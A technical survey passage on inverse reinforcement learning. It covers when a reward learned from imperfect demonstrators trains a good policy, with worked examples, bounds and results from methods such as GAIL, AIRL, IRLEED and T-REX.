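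Sapora and colleagues attribute this to newer methods cutting the inner loop short. Classical IRL optimises a policy fully for each reward, whereas GAIL and its relatives take only a few reinforcement learning steps between reward updates, so each reward only has to improve the current policy. Sapora and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on the runs of all earlier policies, averaged five classifiers, and occasionally restarted the policy during IRL. Training new policies on the learned reward then worked much better. After they added a shaping term, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, to speed up learning, new policies matched or exceeded the demonstrator on the hopper and the humanoid.

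Completing the inner loop isn't enough when the demonstrator is poor, however. In the four-action example, every inner loop is solved exactly, yet the final reward is one whose best action earns nothing. Sapora and colleagues' demonstrators were trained for a long time on the true reward, so a reward that explained them was at least likely to exist.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*) studied rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of short clips, a method that differs from IRL but has the same two loops. They call the policy trained alongside the reward the "sampler" and the one trained afterwards the "relearner". On a simulated running task, they trained samplers for between 1 million and 8 million steps of reinforcement learning, with 50 relearners for each setting. More training made the samplers better and the relearners worse.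 McKinney and colleagues suspect that a well-trained sampler produces mostly clips of good running, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the transition from bad running to good, where a new policy has to begin.

McKinney and colleagues also built a small world of two rooms in which the agent earns reward for staying in one of them. With a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The samplers rarely visited the other room, so the data barely constrained the reward there, and the model sometimes set it too high. When they averaged five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

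Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on real behaviour in *Does Latent Context Help?*, learning rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into hexagons about 7 km wide, froze each reward, and trained new agents on it with three random seeds. The table gives the share of episodes in which an agent reached its destination on routes from ships outside the training data.

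| Frozen reward | Reached the destination |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 9% |
| Weighted sum of features, maximum entropy IRL | 17.5%, after a peak of 38.5% |
| Neural network, simplified AIRL | 59% |
| GAIL's classifier | 62% |
| Neural network, AIRL as Fu and colleagues defined it | 81% |

Every recorded voyage reached its destination, so all the new agents did worse than the ships by this measure. The measure is crude because captains also care about time, fuel and ice, and nobody knows the ships' true reward.

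Agents trained on the weighted sum learned to loiter in high-reward hexagons instead of sailing on, so their success rate fell with further training. The same reward had produced the most realistic routes when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues computed them with the randomness that maximum entropy IRL assumes. The largest deviation from the real route averaged about 46 km. The reward therefore described the ships well but was a bad target for a new learner, as in the four-action problem.

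The claim that GAIL's classifier ends up uninformative holds only if imitation succeeds completely. Imitation presumably fell short here, so GAIL's 62% is compatible with the claim. In one case, new agents trained on the frozen reward did better than the policy trained alongside it. This was a variant of AIRL with an adjustment for each ship, where the new agents reached 59% of destinations and the original policy reached only 4%.

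Some frozen rewards do train good policies. McKinney and colleagues mention an earlier IRL method whose relearners matched the expert. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reports competitive policies from its recovered rewards on a simulated maze and a robot kitchen. In *IR³* (2026), a language model retrained on a reconstructed reward recovered 96–99% of the gains of the model it was imitating. Both were trained from the same starting model, which probably made the retraining easier than training from random behaviour.

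The amount of training matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected hand-written rewards using human feedback and retrained policies from new random starts. The policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but the glucose policy got worse when trained for much longer than during the repair.

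None of these experiments used a deliberately poor demonstrator, so they mostly show how far a policy trained on a frozen reward can fall below a good demonstrator. A policy has less room to do worse than a poor demonstrator, but there may also be no useful reward to learn from that demonstrator's behaviour.

### A small average error can still be costly

The spurious reward in the second room is an example of a general problem, in which a learned reward is accurate on average over the data but still leads to a bad policy.

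Suppose a driver chooses between the proper lane, with a true reward of 0.5, and the hard shoulder, with a true reward of 0. The demonstrator uses the shoulder once in 10,000 choices. The learned reward is correct for the lane but assigns 1 to the shoulder. Its mean squared error on the demonstrator's choices is 1/10,000, but a learner that optimises it always drives on the shoulder and gets a true reward of 0, while the demonstrator averages almost 0.5.

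Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound that shows where the loss comes from. Their setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of language models on a reward model fitted to people's preferences. If L is the mean squared error on the training data, a policy's average learned reward differs from its average true reward by at most

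C × √L.

The coverage coefficient C measures how far the policy's choices are from the training data. C² is the average, over the training data, of the squared ratio of how often the policy makes a choice to how often that choice occurs in the data. For the driver on the shoulder, the ratio is 10,000 for one choice in 10,000 and zero for the rest, so C² is 10,000 and C is 100. The bound is then 100 × 0.01 = 1, which equals the difference between the learned reward of 1 and the true reward of 0.

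If the demonstrator supplied the data, the new policy's loss relative to the demonstrator is bounded. The new policy scores at least as well as the demonstrator on the learned reward, since it optimises that reward. Its true return can therefore be lower only by the learned reward's combined error on the two policies, which is at most (1 + C) × √L. A policy that stays close to the demonstrator has a C near 1, so it can lose little. The possible loss grows with C, and optimisation tends to raise C because it favours whatever scores highest, even if it is rare in the data.

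The bound applies only to tasks with one step, a prompt and a response, and rewards between 0 and 1. It also requires every choice the new policy makes to occur in the training data. This condition fails if the demonstrator never uses the shoulder but the new policy does. The error on the data can then be exactly zero while the loss is just as large.

A low enough error guarantees a small loss when the data cover every choice. If each choice makes up at least a share p of the data, C is at most 1/√p, so an error below p × ε² keeps the two rewards within ε of each other. With p at 1/10,000 and ε at 0.1, the error must be below one in a million. Real tasks have far more than 10,000 possible situations, so they require a far smaller error.

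IRL is at a greater disadvantage here than RLHF. Tang and colleagues note that L is usually impossible to observe even with preference data, and IRL has only behaviour to learn from. The outer loop compensates by correcting the reward after each new policy, which training on a frozen reward does not do. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses a similar idea for rewards from an automated judge. Its bound also multiplies an error by a coverage factor, which can be arbitrarily large even when the error is small. It proposes collecting human ratings on the kinds of answers that policies would produce on the way from one reward's optimum to the other's.

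### When the environment changes

A new environment can raise the coverage coefficient even if the policy stays the same, because the same actions lead to states that the demonstrator never visited. In a grid world, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted a reward directly to the true reward values on an expert's moves, and it matched them closely on those moves. In a changed version of the world, the learned reward would have sent an agent to an object that destroys the goal, for a true return of 0.

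Shaping terms also stop being harmless. Fu and colleagues consider a learned reward for taking action a in state s,

r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s),

where T(s, a) is the state that the action leads to and Φ is any function of the state. In the original environment the added terms cancel over a whole drive. Suppose that turning left at a junction used to lead towards home, which Φ values highly, and that roadworks now send the left lane into a dead end. The stored reward for turning left still includes the value of the old destination, so a new policy turns into the dead end.

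Fu and colleagues prove that, to give the right policy under every possible set of transitions, a reward must depend only on the state. Conversely, if IRL recovers a state-only reward that gives the right policy in one environment, that reward gives the right policy under any transitions, provided the true reward also depends only on the state and the original environment meets a technical condition on how its states connect. Their analysis assumes an optimal demonstrator.

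Another solution is to watch the demonstrator in several environments. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin, Jiang and Singh, the program chooses the tasks and halves its uncertainty about each state's reward with every demonstration, so the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. This result also assumes that the human always acts optimally.

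*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* drops this assumption in an appendix. It supposes that the demonstrator optimises a reward slightly different from the true one, with some randomness, and keeps to that same reward in every environment. This covers a person who is a little mistaken about the task, or a little more random than the program assumes. Let ε_mis be the demonstrator's largest shortfall from the best policy in any of the training environments. The result is that, up to constant factors, the learner's shortfall in each of these environments is at most

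(an estimation error that shrinks with more demonstrations) + ε_mis.

More demonstrations never remove the second term. With unlimited data, the learner's policy in each training environment becomes the demonstrator's own, so the two do equally well. With limited data, the constants in the proof multiply ε_mis by about 16, so the result doesn't rule out a learner that does worse than the demonstrator.

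"Slightly different" here means that, in the directions the demonstrations can reveal, the demonstrator's reward weights lie within 1/R of the true ones, where R = η × B × H × (H + 1). H is the number of steps, B the largest size of the feature list, and η the inverse temperature, which is higher for less random demonstrators. The paper's experiments use H = 100, B = 1 and η = 20, so R is 202,000 and the weights, whose total length is at most 1, may be off by about 0.000005. A novice driver's weights would be much further off. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work for worse demonstrators that the proof doesn't cover.

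Environments outside the training set add a further error, from aspects of the reward that matter there but that no training environment revealed. More demonstrations don't reduce this error either. The paper reports its effect on 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations by an optimal demonstrator. The table gives the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set.

| Method | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
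|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing which environments to watch | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Rewards learned in a single environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions when tested in 1,000 new environments. These were small artificial problems with 20 states and five actions, in which any action could lead somewhere new. Sapora and colleagues found the opposite on their robots, where new policies trained on the improved reward beat copying after milder changes to the environment. In one test a random action replaced the chosen one 5% of the time, and in the other the robots' limb lengths and joint ranges varied.

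## What does a learned reward make of a demonstrator's mistakes?

Most of the experiments on frozen rewards used skilled demonstrators. A poor demonstrator makes many mistakes, and an IRL program has to fit a reward to those as well.

A novice driver may miss the correct turning through inattention, or because the novice wrongly believes that the road is a dead end. Inattention causes random slips, so the novice still takes the turning on most days. The false belief causes a systematic error, which the novice repeats every day. Most IRL methods allow for random slips but treat a systematic error as a preference, so a policy trained on the learned reward also avoids the turning, often more consistently than the novice did.

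This happens because every method needs a model of how rewards lead to behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes the usual model as optimal behaviour plus "decision-noise". Maximum entropy IRL uses a version that psychologists and economists call Boltzmann rationality, which allows for mistakes but assumes they are rarer the more reward they lose. The method therefore infers a high reward for anything the demonstrator does often.

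### A courier with three routes

A courier makes the same delivery every day and takes route A on 50% of days, route B on 30% and route C on 20%. Under maximum entropy IRL, the probability of a route is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward divided by the temperature. With the temperature at 1, the rewards that fit are the logarithms of the frequencies, about −0.69 for A, −1.20 for B and −1.61 for C. (Adding the same constant to all three changes nothing.)

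A new learner trained on these rewards at temperature T picks each route with probability proportional to the courier's frequency for that route raised to the power 1/T. At T = 1 the learner copies the courier. At T = 0.5 the frequencies are squared, giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum of 0.38 gives probabilities of 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. At T = 0 the learner always takes A.

The table gives the learner's average true return in two cases. In the first, the routes are truly worth 10, 5 and 0, so the courier favours the best route and sometimes takes a worse one by mistake. In the second, they are worth 0, 10 and 5, perhaps because roadworks have ruined A and the courier hasn't noticed.

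| Temperature | A | B | C | Return if worth 10, 5, 0 | Return if worth 0, 10, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the courier) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The courier's record is the same in both cases, so the learned reward is too, and another year of observation would not change it. Reinforcement learning also works perfectly in both. The better it optimises the learned reward, the further the learner's performance rises above the courier's in one case and falls below it in the other.

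A systematic error doesn't always make the learner worse. If the routes are worth 8, 10 and 0, the courier wrongly prefers A to B and averages 7, but a learner that always takes A earns 8. At temperature zero, the learner does worse than the courier exactly when the courier's favourite route is worth less than the courier's average.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding condition for finding the best policy in tasks with many steps. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality and has unlimited data is sure to learn a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward if and only if the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and its most frequent action in every state is a best action. The exact frequencies don't matter. A wrong guess about the demonstrator's temperature doesn't matter either because,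 as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, a demonstrator who is twice as random behaves like one whose rewards are all half as large. Skalse and Abate also prove that a program that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator is not robust to any deviation from that assumption.

The rule about the most frequent action can fail when a method rewards randomness over a whole task, as maximum entropy IRL does. Suppose a left turn leads to one route worth 10.5 and a right turn leads to ten routes worth 10 each. The entropy bonus for having ten routes is ln 10, or about 2.3, so the model predicts a right turn about six times as often as a left turn, even though the left route is worth more. A program that uses this model can therefore still learn that left is better from a demonstrator who turns right six times as often.

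### Mistakes that look like wishes

Real systematic errors often come from false beliefs, poor planning or forgetfulness. In an essay on IRL with a wrong model of the demonstrator, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes the person knew the opening hours must attribute the trip to another motive, such as a liking for walks. Similarly, a program that ignores forgetfulness may infer that someone who keeps forgetting passwords enjoys resetting them.

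In Steinhardt and Evans's example, Alice, a procrastinator, has nine days to finish a tedious paper. Working gives her a reward of −1, and finishing gives her a reward of R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. A rational agent would do the work on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last day, as people often do with tasks they care about. Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on her choices one day at a time. After six days of waiting, a program that assumed an optimal agent with some random noise assigned a very high probability to R being below 1, which would mean the paper was not worth writing. A second program, which allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate penalties, never assigned this a high probability.

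A policy trained on the reward the first program had inferred by day six would never write the paper. Alice does finish it, so by her own standard she would outperform the policy, despite being a poor planner. When she finally worked on day nine, the first program's estimate of R returned to roughly its starting value, because it could explain the whole sequence only as very random behaviour.

Fitting the demonstrator's behaviour more closely might not improve the learned reward. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve a goal on day 100, a program that infers that the person loves boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A program that accounts for the goal but gets some details wrong could easily predict fewer days correctly.

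### Why a perfect model of behaviour gives only imitation

Christiano makes the general argument in an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem. Suppose a program has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It still has to work out, at least approximately, what the person wants, and Christiano regards this problem as wide open.

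Machine learning normally improves a model by making it more accurate. The most accurate model of a person is the table of their choices, and a program that acts on the table imitates the person exactly, mistakes included. To do better, the program must depart from the table, so it needs a model of which entries are mistakes. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" because it determines what the program discards and what it keeps. Ordinary training can't produce an error model, since the mistakes in the table aren't labeled and so there is nothing to score its guesses against.

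In the courier example, a learner at temperature 1 has a perfect model of the courier and earns exactly what the courier earns. At lower temperatures it earns more only if the designer was right to treat routes B and C as slips. If the courier's mistake is route A, treating B and C as slips removes the choices that were earning money.

Christiano accepts that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. But they can fail even in narrow domains, as they did when one out-of-date belief about a road ruined the courier's learner.

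A better science of human error might supply the missing model, though Christiano thinks describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than describing all of human behaviour. He also suspects cognitive science might show the question to be badly defined.

### Behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a stronger result in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. They model a person as a reward paired with a planner. The planner is a function that maps any reward to a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and ignorance. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

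For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore its input and always return the observed policy. A courier who always takes route A may be a competent planner who likes A, a planner who always makes the worst choice and hates A, or someone who takes A regardless and would benefit most from B. Rewards are ambiguous even when the demonstrator is known to be optimal. Not knowing how the demonstrator plans adds a further ambiguity, which watching the demonstrator in more environments may not resolve.

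When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. "Do the worst thing" is about as short a rule as "do the best thing", and a reward with its sign reversed is about as simple as the original. The simplest pairs of rule and reward that fit the behaviour are generally degenerate.

They also quantify the possible loss. Suppose the best policy under some reward earns 10, the worst earns 0, and the learner's policy earns 7, a shortfall of 3. If the true reward is the negative of that one, the learner's policy earns −7 and the best earns 0, a shortfall of 7. Whatever policy the learner chooses, the two shortfalls add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5. In general, every policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall any policy can have. Observing the person doesn't lower this bound,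 because the observations don't rule out any reward.

The theorem compares the learner with the best policy, but it also has a consequence for the comparison with the demonstrator. An exact copy of the demonstrator earns the same as the demonstrator under every reward. For any policy that behaves differently, some reward penalises the actions it takes more often than the demonstrator and favours those it takes less often. The policy does worse than the demonstrator under that reward, and the demonstrations cannot rule the reward out. So without an assumption about the demonstrator's skill, an exact copy is the only policy guaranteed not to do worse.

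Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation can supply. They discuss an earlier study that inferred simulated diners' tastes in restaurants quite well from their movements. They attribute its success to its considering only six planners, none of which was perverse. Even then, some of its conclusions took the form of "either the diner is very random or the diner falls for temptation". The impossibility result covers worst cases over every conceivable planner, so it doesn't imply that reasonable assumptions will usually fail, but it does mean that they can't be checked against data.

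### What a slightly wrong model costs

Any practical assumption about a demonstrator will be a little wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong assumption can lead to either a slightly wrong reward or a very wrong one.

Their program finds the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most likely under its model of the demonstrator. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator's true policy. This divergence is zero when the model and the policy give every action the same probability. The reward's error is the squared distance between the learned and true parameters.

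Hong and colleagues prove that for any task with continuous actions, any data set and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who stays as close as you like to the model, in every state and under every reward, but whose data lead to a squared error of more than half the largest possible. Every recorded action is the one this demonstrator was most likely to take, so the error doesn't come from unlucky data. The proof changes the demonstrator's policy only at the recorded actions. If the novice once turned the wheel by 3.127 degrees, the probability density at exactly 3.127 degrees can change drastically without affecting how the novice drives. Hong and colleagues consider this case adversarial and unlikely in practice.

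Their more hopeful result requires the probabilities of actions to vary smoothly with the reward, a condition called strong log-concavity with a constant c. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less popular, raising it further must not make the action popular again. Under this condition the expected squared error is at most

(2/c) × (average KL divergence between the demonstrator and the model).

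Improving the model then lowers the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two biases, a false idea of how actions work and short-sightedness. Suppose the program assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the demonstrator really uses 0.89, with five actions and rewards no larger than 1. The bound is

2 × 5 × 1 / ((1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.89)) × 0.01 ≈ 9,

which is large enough to permit very different behaviour. The bound shows that the error must shrink as the bias does, but for a bias of ordinary size it promises little.

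The experiments were more encouraging than the bound, since small divergences went with small reward errors in all of them. In three grid worlds, the agent could head for a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer point worth 1, with lava in between and a 30% chance that any move would go astray. The simulated demonstrators underestimated that chance or were too short-sighted. In the Lunar Lander game, the unknown was the position of the landing pad. Some demonstrators misjudged their engines, and others had stopped training early.

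Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The reward error fell steadily as the program's model moved from a near-optimal pilot towards the real players. However, each of these experiments had only one unknown number in its reward, which left little room for a large error. The simulated learners also had fixed policies, whereas a real novice improves during the recording. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses this problem and notes that earlier work on modelling human error assumes a fixed policy.

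Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring errors by how far apart the reward values are. If the courier's routes are worth 0.01, 0 and 0, and the learned rewards are −0.01, 0 and 0, the values are almost the same but rank the routes in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance from 0 to 1 that equals 0 only when two rewards rank all policies identically. A distance of 0.5 means that the rewards are almost unrelated.

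By this measure, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, the form of maximum entropy IRL for tasks that involve chance, give no useful guarantee if the demonstrator's policy changes even slightly. For example, a nearly indifferent courier who takes routes A, B and C with frequencies 0.334, 0.333 and 0.333 seems to prefer A, while one with frequencies 0.333, 0.333 and 0.334 seems to prefer C. The difference of 0.001 is too small to detect in any realistic record, but it changes the policy that a zero-temperature learner adopts.

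Any error in the discount factor, however small, can also push the distance to 0.5 or beyond. If the program assumes 0.90, the data can't rule out a shaping term of 0.90 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) in the reward. If the true discount factor is 0.91, the terms no longer cancel, and each step leaves a remainder of −0.01 × Φ(s′). Where Φ is 1,000, that is −10 per step, which can outweigh the rest of the reward. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a program that is slightly wrong about where actions lead.

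These results concern the worst reward in a very large class. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a narrower class might exclude the troublesome cases, but the designer then has to be sure that it still contains the true reward. Hong and colleagues' one-number rewards are an extreme example of a narrow class. A neural network that scores every state and action is much closer to Skalse and Abate's setting. Neither analysis compares the learner's return with the demonstrator's. A badly wrong reward does harm only when somebody optimises it harder or uses it in another environment, and the learner stops matching the demonstrator's behaviour.

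### Learning the mistakes from data

If nobody knows a demonstrator's biases in advance, a program might learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that assumes noisy rationality can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish late.

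They generated grid worlds of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards, and simulated demonstrators with known biases. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged how often a move would go astray, and others gave too much weight to immediate rewards, so a small reward on the way could tempt them to stop. Each demonstrator also had a noisy version. A neural network replaced the planner, and the program adjusted the network and the rewards until together they reproduced 8,000 demonstrated policies.

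Because of the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions, including that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar worlds. One version of the program also received the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 worlds. The other received no true rewards but began with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner. The table shows what a perfect planner earned by optimising the inferred rewards, as a share of the largest possible return.

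| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average over all demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, network planner | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Boltzmann-rational, network planner | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Planner learned, with 7,000 known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Planner learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Planner learned, no helpful start | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fixed model, exact planner | 71.9% | 98.1% |

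Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. Without a helpful starting point it was almost worthless, as the impossibility result would suggest, because the program has no way to determine whether the demonstrator is pursuing rewards or avoiding them.

An exact planner did far better than any network when the demonstrator was optimal. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias. Their averages support a milder conclusion, because the exact planner averaged 71.9% over all demonstrators, well below the learned planners. The exact planner seems to have done badly with some of the biased or noisy demonstrators.

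The biased demonstrators' own returns aren't reported. For an optimal demonstrator, though, the right-hand column also shows how far the learner fell below its demonstrator, because an optimal demonstrator earns the maximum. Wrongly assuming that an optimal demonstrator was noisy reduced the return by 26%.

### Several demonstrators with different mistakes

Records from several couriers who disagree might reveal that the favourite route is bad, which one courier's record can't do. Merely pooling the records doesn't help, though. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* tests pooling on a grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knows one portal and otherwise walks as if there were none. Most demonstrators therefore walk past any given portal, and a reward fitted to their pooled records favours doing the same. The error is how far the truly best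 policy falls short under the learned reward. With maximum entropy IRL, it was 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with 20.

The study proposes a different method, in which the designer states how far each demonstrator may be from the best policy. The program keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within the stated limit. The method's shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. In a second test, a small language model learned a reward for arithmetic problems from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five calculating tools. The maximum entropy reward was higher for a fully correct answer than for one with a mistake only 32% of the time, compared with 70% for the new method and 50% for a reward that is the same for every answer. Training a policy on the maximum entropy reward would therefore encourage mistakes.

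The stated limits are a normative assumption and can be wrong. The courier with the ruined favourite route earns 4, which is 6 less than the best route earns, so a limit of 5 would make the program rule out the true reward. From the remaining rewards, the method picks the one that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy that is supposed to be worse. Choosing routes at random is the natural baseline, but it earns 5, which is more than this courier earns.

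IRLEED, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025), needs no such limits. It estimates a deviation and a precision for each demonstrator. The deviation represents systematic error and is added to a reward that all demonstrators share. The precision is lower for demonstrators who make more random slips. IRLEED adjusts each deviation until its predictions match that demonstrator's feature totals. It fits the shared reward to all the demonstrators at once, giving more weight to the precise ones, and then trains the policy on the shared reward alone. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that ordinary IRL on the pooled records merely matches the average demonstrator when all contribute the same number of runs.

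In grid worlds with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED's policy earned on average 30.3% more reward than maximum entropy IRL's over 121 combinations of precision and bias. The gain was largest for demonstrators who were precise but biased. The next table gives results from two control games with three demonstrators at a time, scaled so that the best demonstrator's return is 1. The comparison method, IQ, learns from the same data without modelling individual demonstrators.

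| Demonstrators | Game | Average demonstrator | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased and random | Cartpole | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Biased and random | Lunar Lander | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Biased, not random | Cartpole | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Biased, not random | Lunar Lander | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in all four cases. IQ also beat the average demonstrator in all four, although under the theorem, pooling should only match the average. The theorem assumes exact feature matching at a set level of randomness, which IQ probably didn't reproduce.

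The gains were smaller when the data were more realistic. On two Atari games, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined runs by a trained program with recordings of human players, in which the screenshots had different colours and timing. On the combined data, IRLEED scored 17% more than IQ and 41% more than an earlier method that also estimates skill but copies actions directly. For a simulated hopping robot, they used one run each from a good, a middling and a barely trained policy, with returns of 3,457, 2,121 and 216. IRLEED did better than IQ on the mixture but worse than it did with the good run alone.

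Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that IRLEED finds a better reward than ordinary IRL. Behaviour depends only on the sum of the shared reward and a demonstrator's deviation, so a program could fit the data perfectly with a shared reward of zero and deviations that account for all the behaviour. IRLEED therefore penalises large deviations, which favours a shared reward close to what the demonstrators have in common, including their shared mistakes. If every courier in the firm uses the same out-of-date map, the error ends up in the shared reward, and a learner that optimises that reward will take the ruined route every day.

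## When can a learner surpass a poor demonstrator, and when does the attempt backfire?

The courier who favours route A leaves the same record whether A is the best route or a ruined one, so you can't tell from the record whether always taking A would raise or lower the return. To surpass a poor demonstrator reliably, a learner needs outside information that separates these cases, such as which features are good or which demonstrations are better than others, and that information can be wrong.

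### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game between two players. One picks a policy, and the other picks the reward weights that make this policy look as bad as possible next to the demonstrator. The designer defines the features so that more of each is better, other things being equal. The weights therefore can't be negative, and they add up to 1. The value of the game is

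v\* = max over ψ of the minimum over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μE],

where ψ is a mixture of policies, μ(ψ) is its list of feature expectations and μE is the demonstrator's. This value is never negative. By a theorem of John von Neumann, it stays the same if the reward player moves first, and the policy player can then respond with the best policy for a known reward, which does at least as well as the demonstrator.

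The algorithm plays the game over many rounds. It starts with equal weights, and the inner loop finds the best policy for that reward. The program then shifts weight from features on which this policy is well ahead of the demonstrator to features on which it lags, and runs the inner loop again. It finally returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. For a normalised error of 0.1, the theorem requires about 9,300 rounds with 10 features and about 28,000 with 1,000. The guarantee has no upper limit:

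V(ψ) ≥ V(πE) + v\* − ε.

In the two-feature driving example, the designer would use sensible speed as one feature and the negative of tailgating as the other. The novice's totals are then 7 and −3, and the flawless driver's are 10 and 0. The flawless driver leads by 3 on both features, so the lead is 3 under every permitted choice of weights, and v\* is 3.

The game value v\* is positive only if some mixture of policies beats the demonstrator on every feature. If the demonstrator already drives at top speed, no mixture can beat it on speed, so v\* is 0 and the theorem guarantees only that the learner will do at most ε worse than the demonstrator.

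Adding a negated copy of each feature makes the learner mimic the demonstrator again, because the reward player can put all the weight on whichever copy is unfavourable to the learner. If the learner's total for sensible speed is 3 higher than the novice's, its total for the negated copy is 3 lower. The learner can avoid a loss only by matching the demonstrator exactly on every feature, so v\* is 0. Syed and Schapire recommend including both copies of any feature whose sign is uncertain. The learner must then match the demonstrator on that feature. It may still improve on the others, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

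Learning a reward weight with the wrong sign can make the learner worse than the demonstrator. Suppose the novice is driving a van full of glass, and normal speed breaks some of it, so the true weight on speed is −0.6. The novice's return is −0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 3 = −5.4. A learner that learns a positive weight on speed drives like the flawless driver and has a return of −6.0.

In Syed and Schapire's driving test, the learner that watched the bad driver got the same results as the learner that watched nobody, so its improvement came entirely from the signs of the reward weights.

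### Ranking the demonstrations

A ranking also gives the learner information that is missing from the behaviour. If a dispatcher who knows about the roadworks ranks a day on route B above a day on C, and C above A, a reward that fits the ranking is highest for B, so a learner that optimises it earns 10, while the courier earns 4.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called T-REX. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and R(i) is the sum of these rewards over demonstration i. For each pair in which demonstration j ranks above i, the loss is

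−ln [ e^R(j) / (e^R(i) + e^R(j)) ].

If the better demonstration has a total predicted reward of 2 and the worse one a total of 1, the loss is 0.31. If the totals are reversed, the loss is 1.31. A reward of zero everywhere has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so training moves away from it, whereas in ordinary IRL it explains any demonstration perfectly. T-REX gets more training data by comparing short clips from the demonstrations, but this makes the labels noisier because a bad run can contain a good stretch.

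T-REX then freezes the reward and trains a policy on it. It has no outer loop to compare that policy with the demonstrations, so it has the same risks as any method that trains on a frozen reward.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game they used 12 demonstrations, ranked by true score, from a program at different stages of its training. They hid the score display from the reward network. They gave GAIL 10 demonstrations from the version of the program that had produced the best run. The table gives average scores.

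| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 686 | 3,335.7 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 14.5 | 221.3 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 39.8 | 586.8 | 0.28 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 6,742 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −15.6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 627 | 32,345.8 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 373.3 | 747.3 | 0 |
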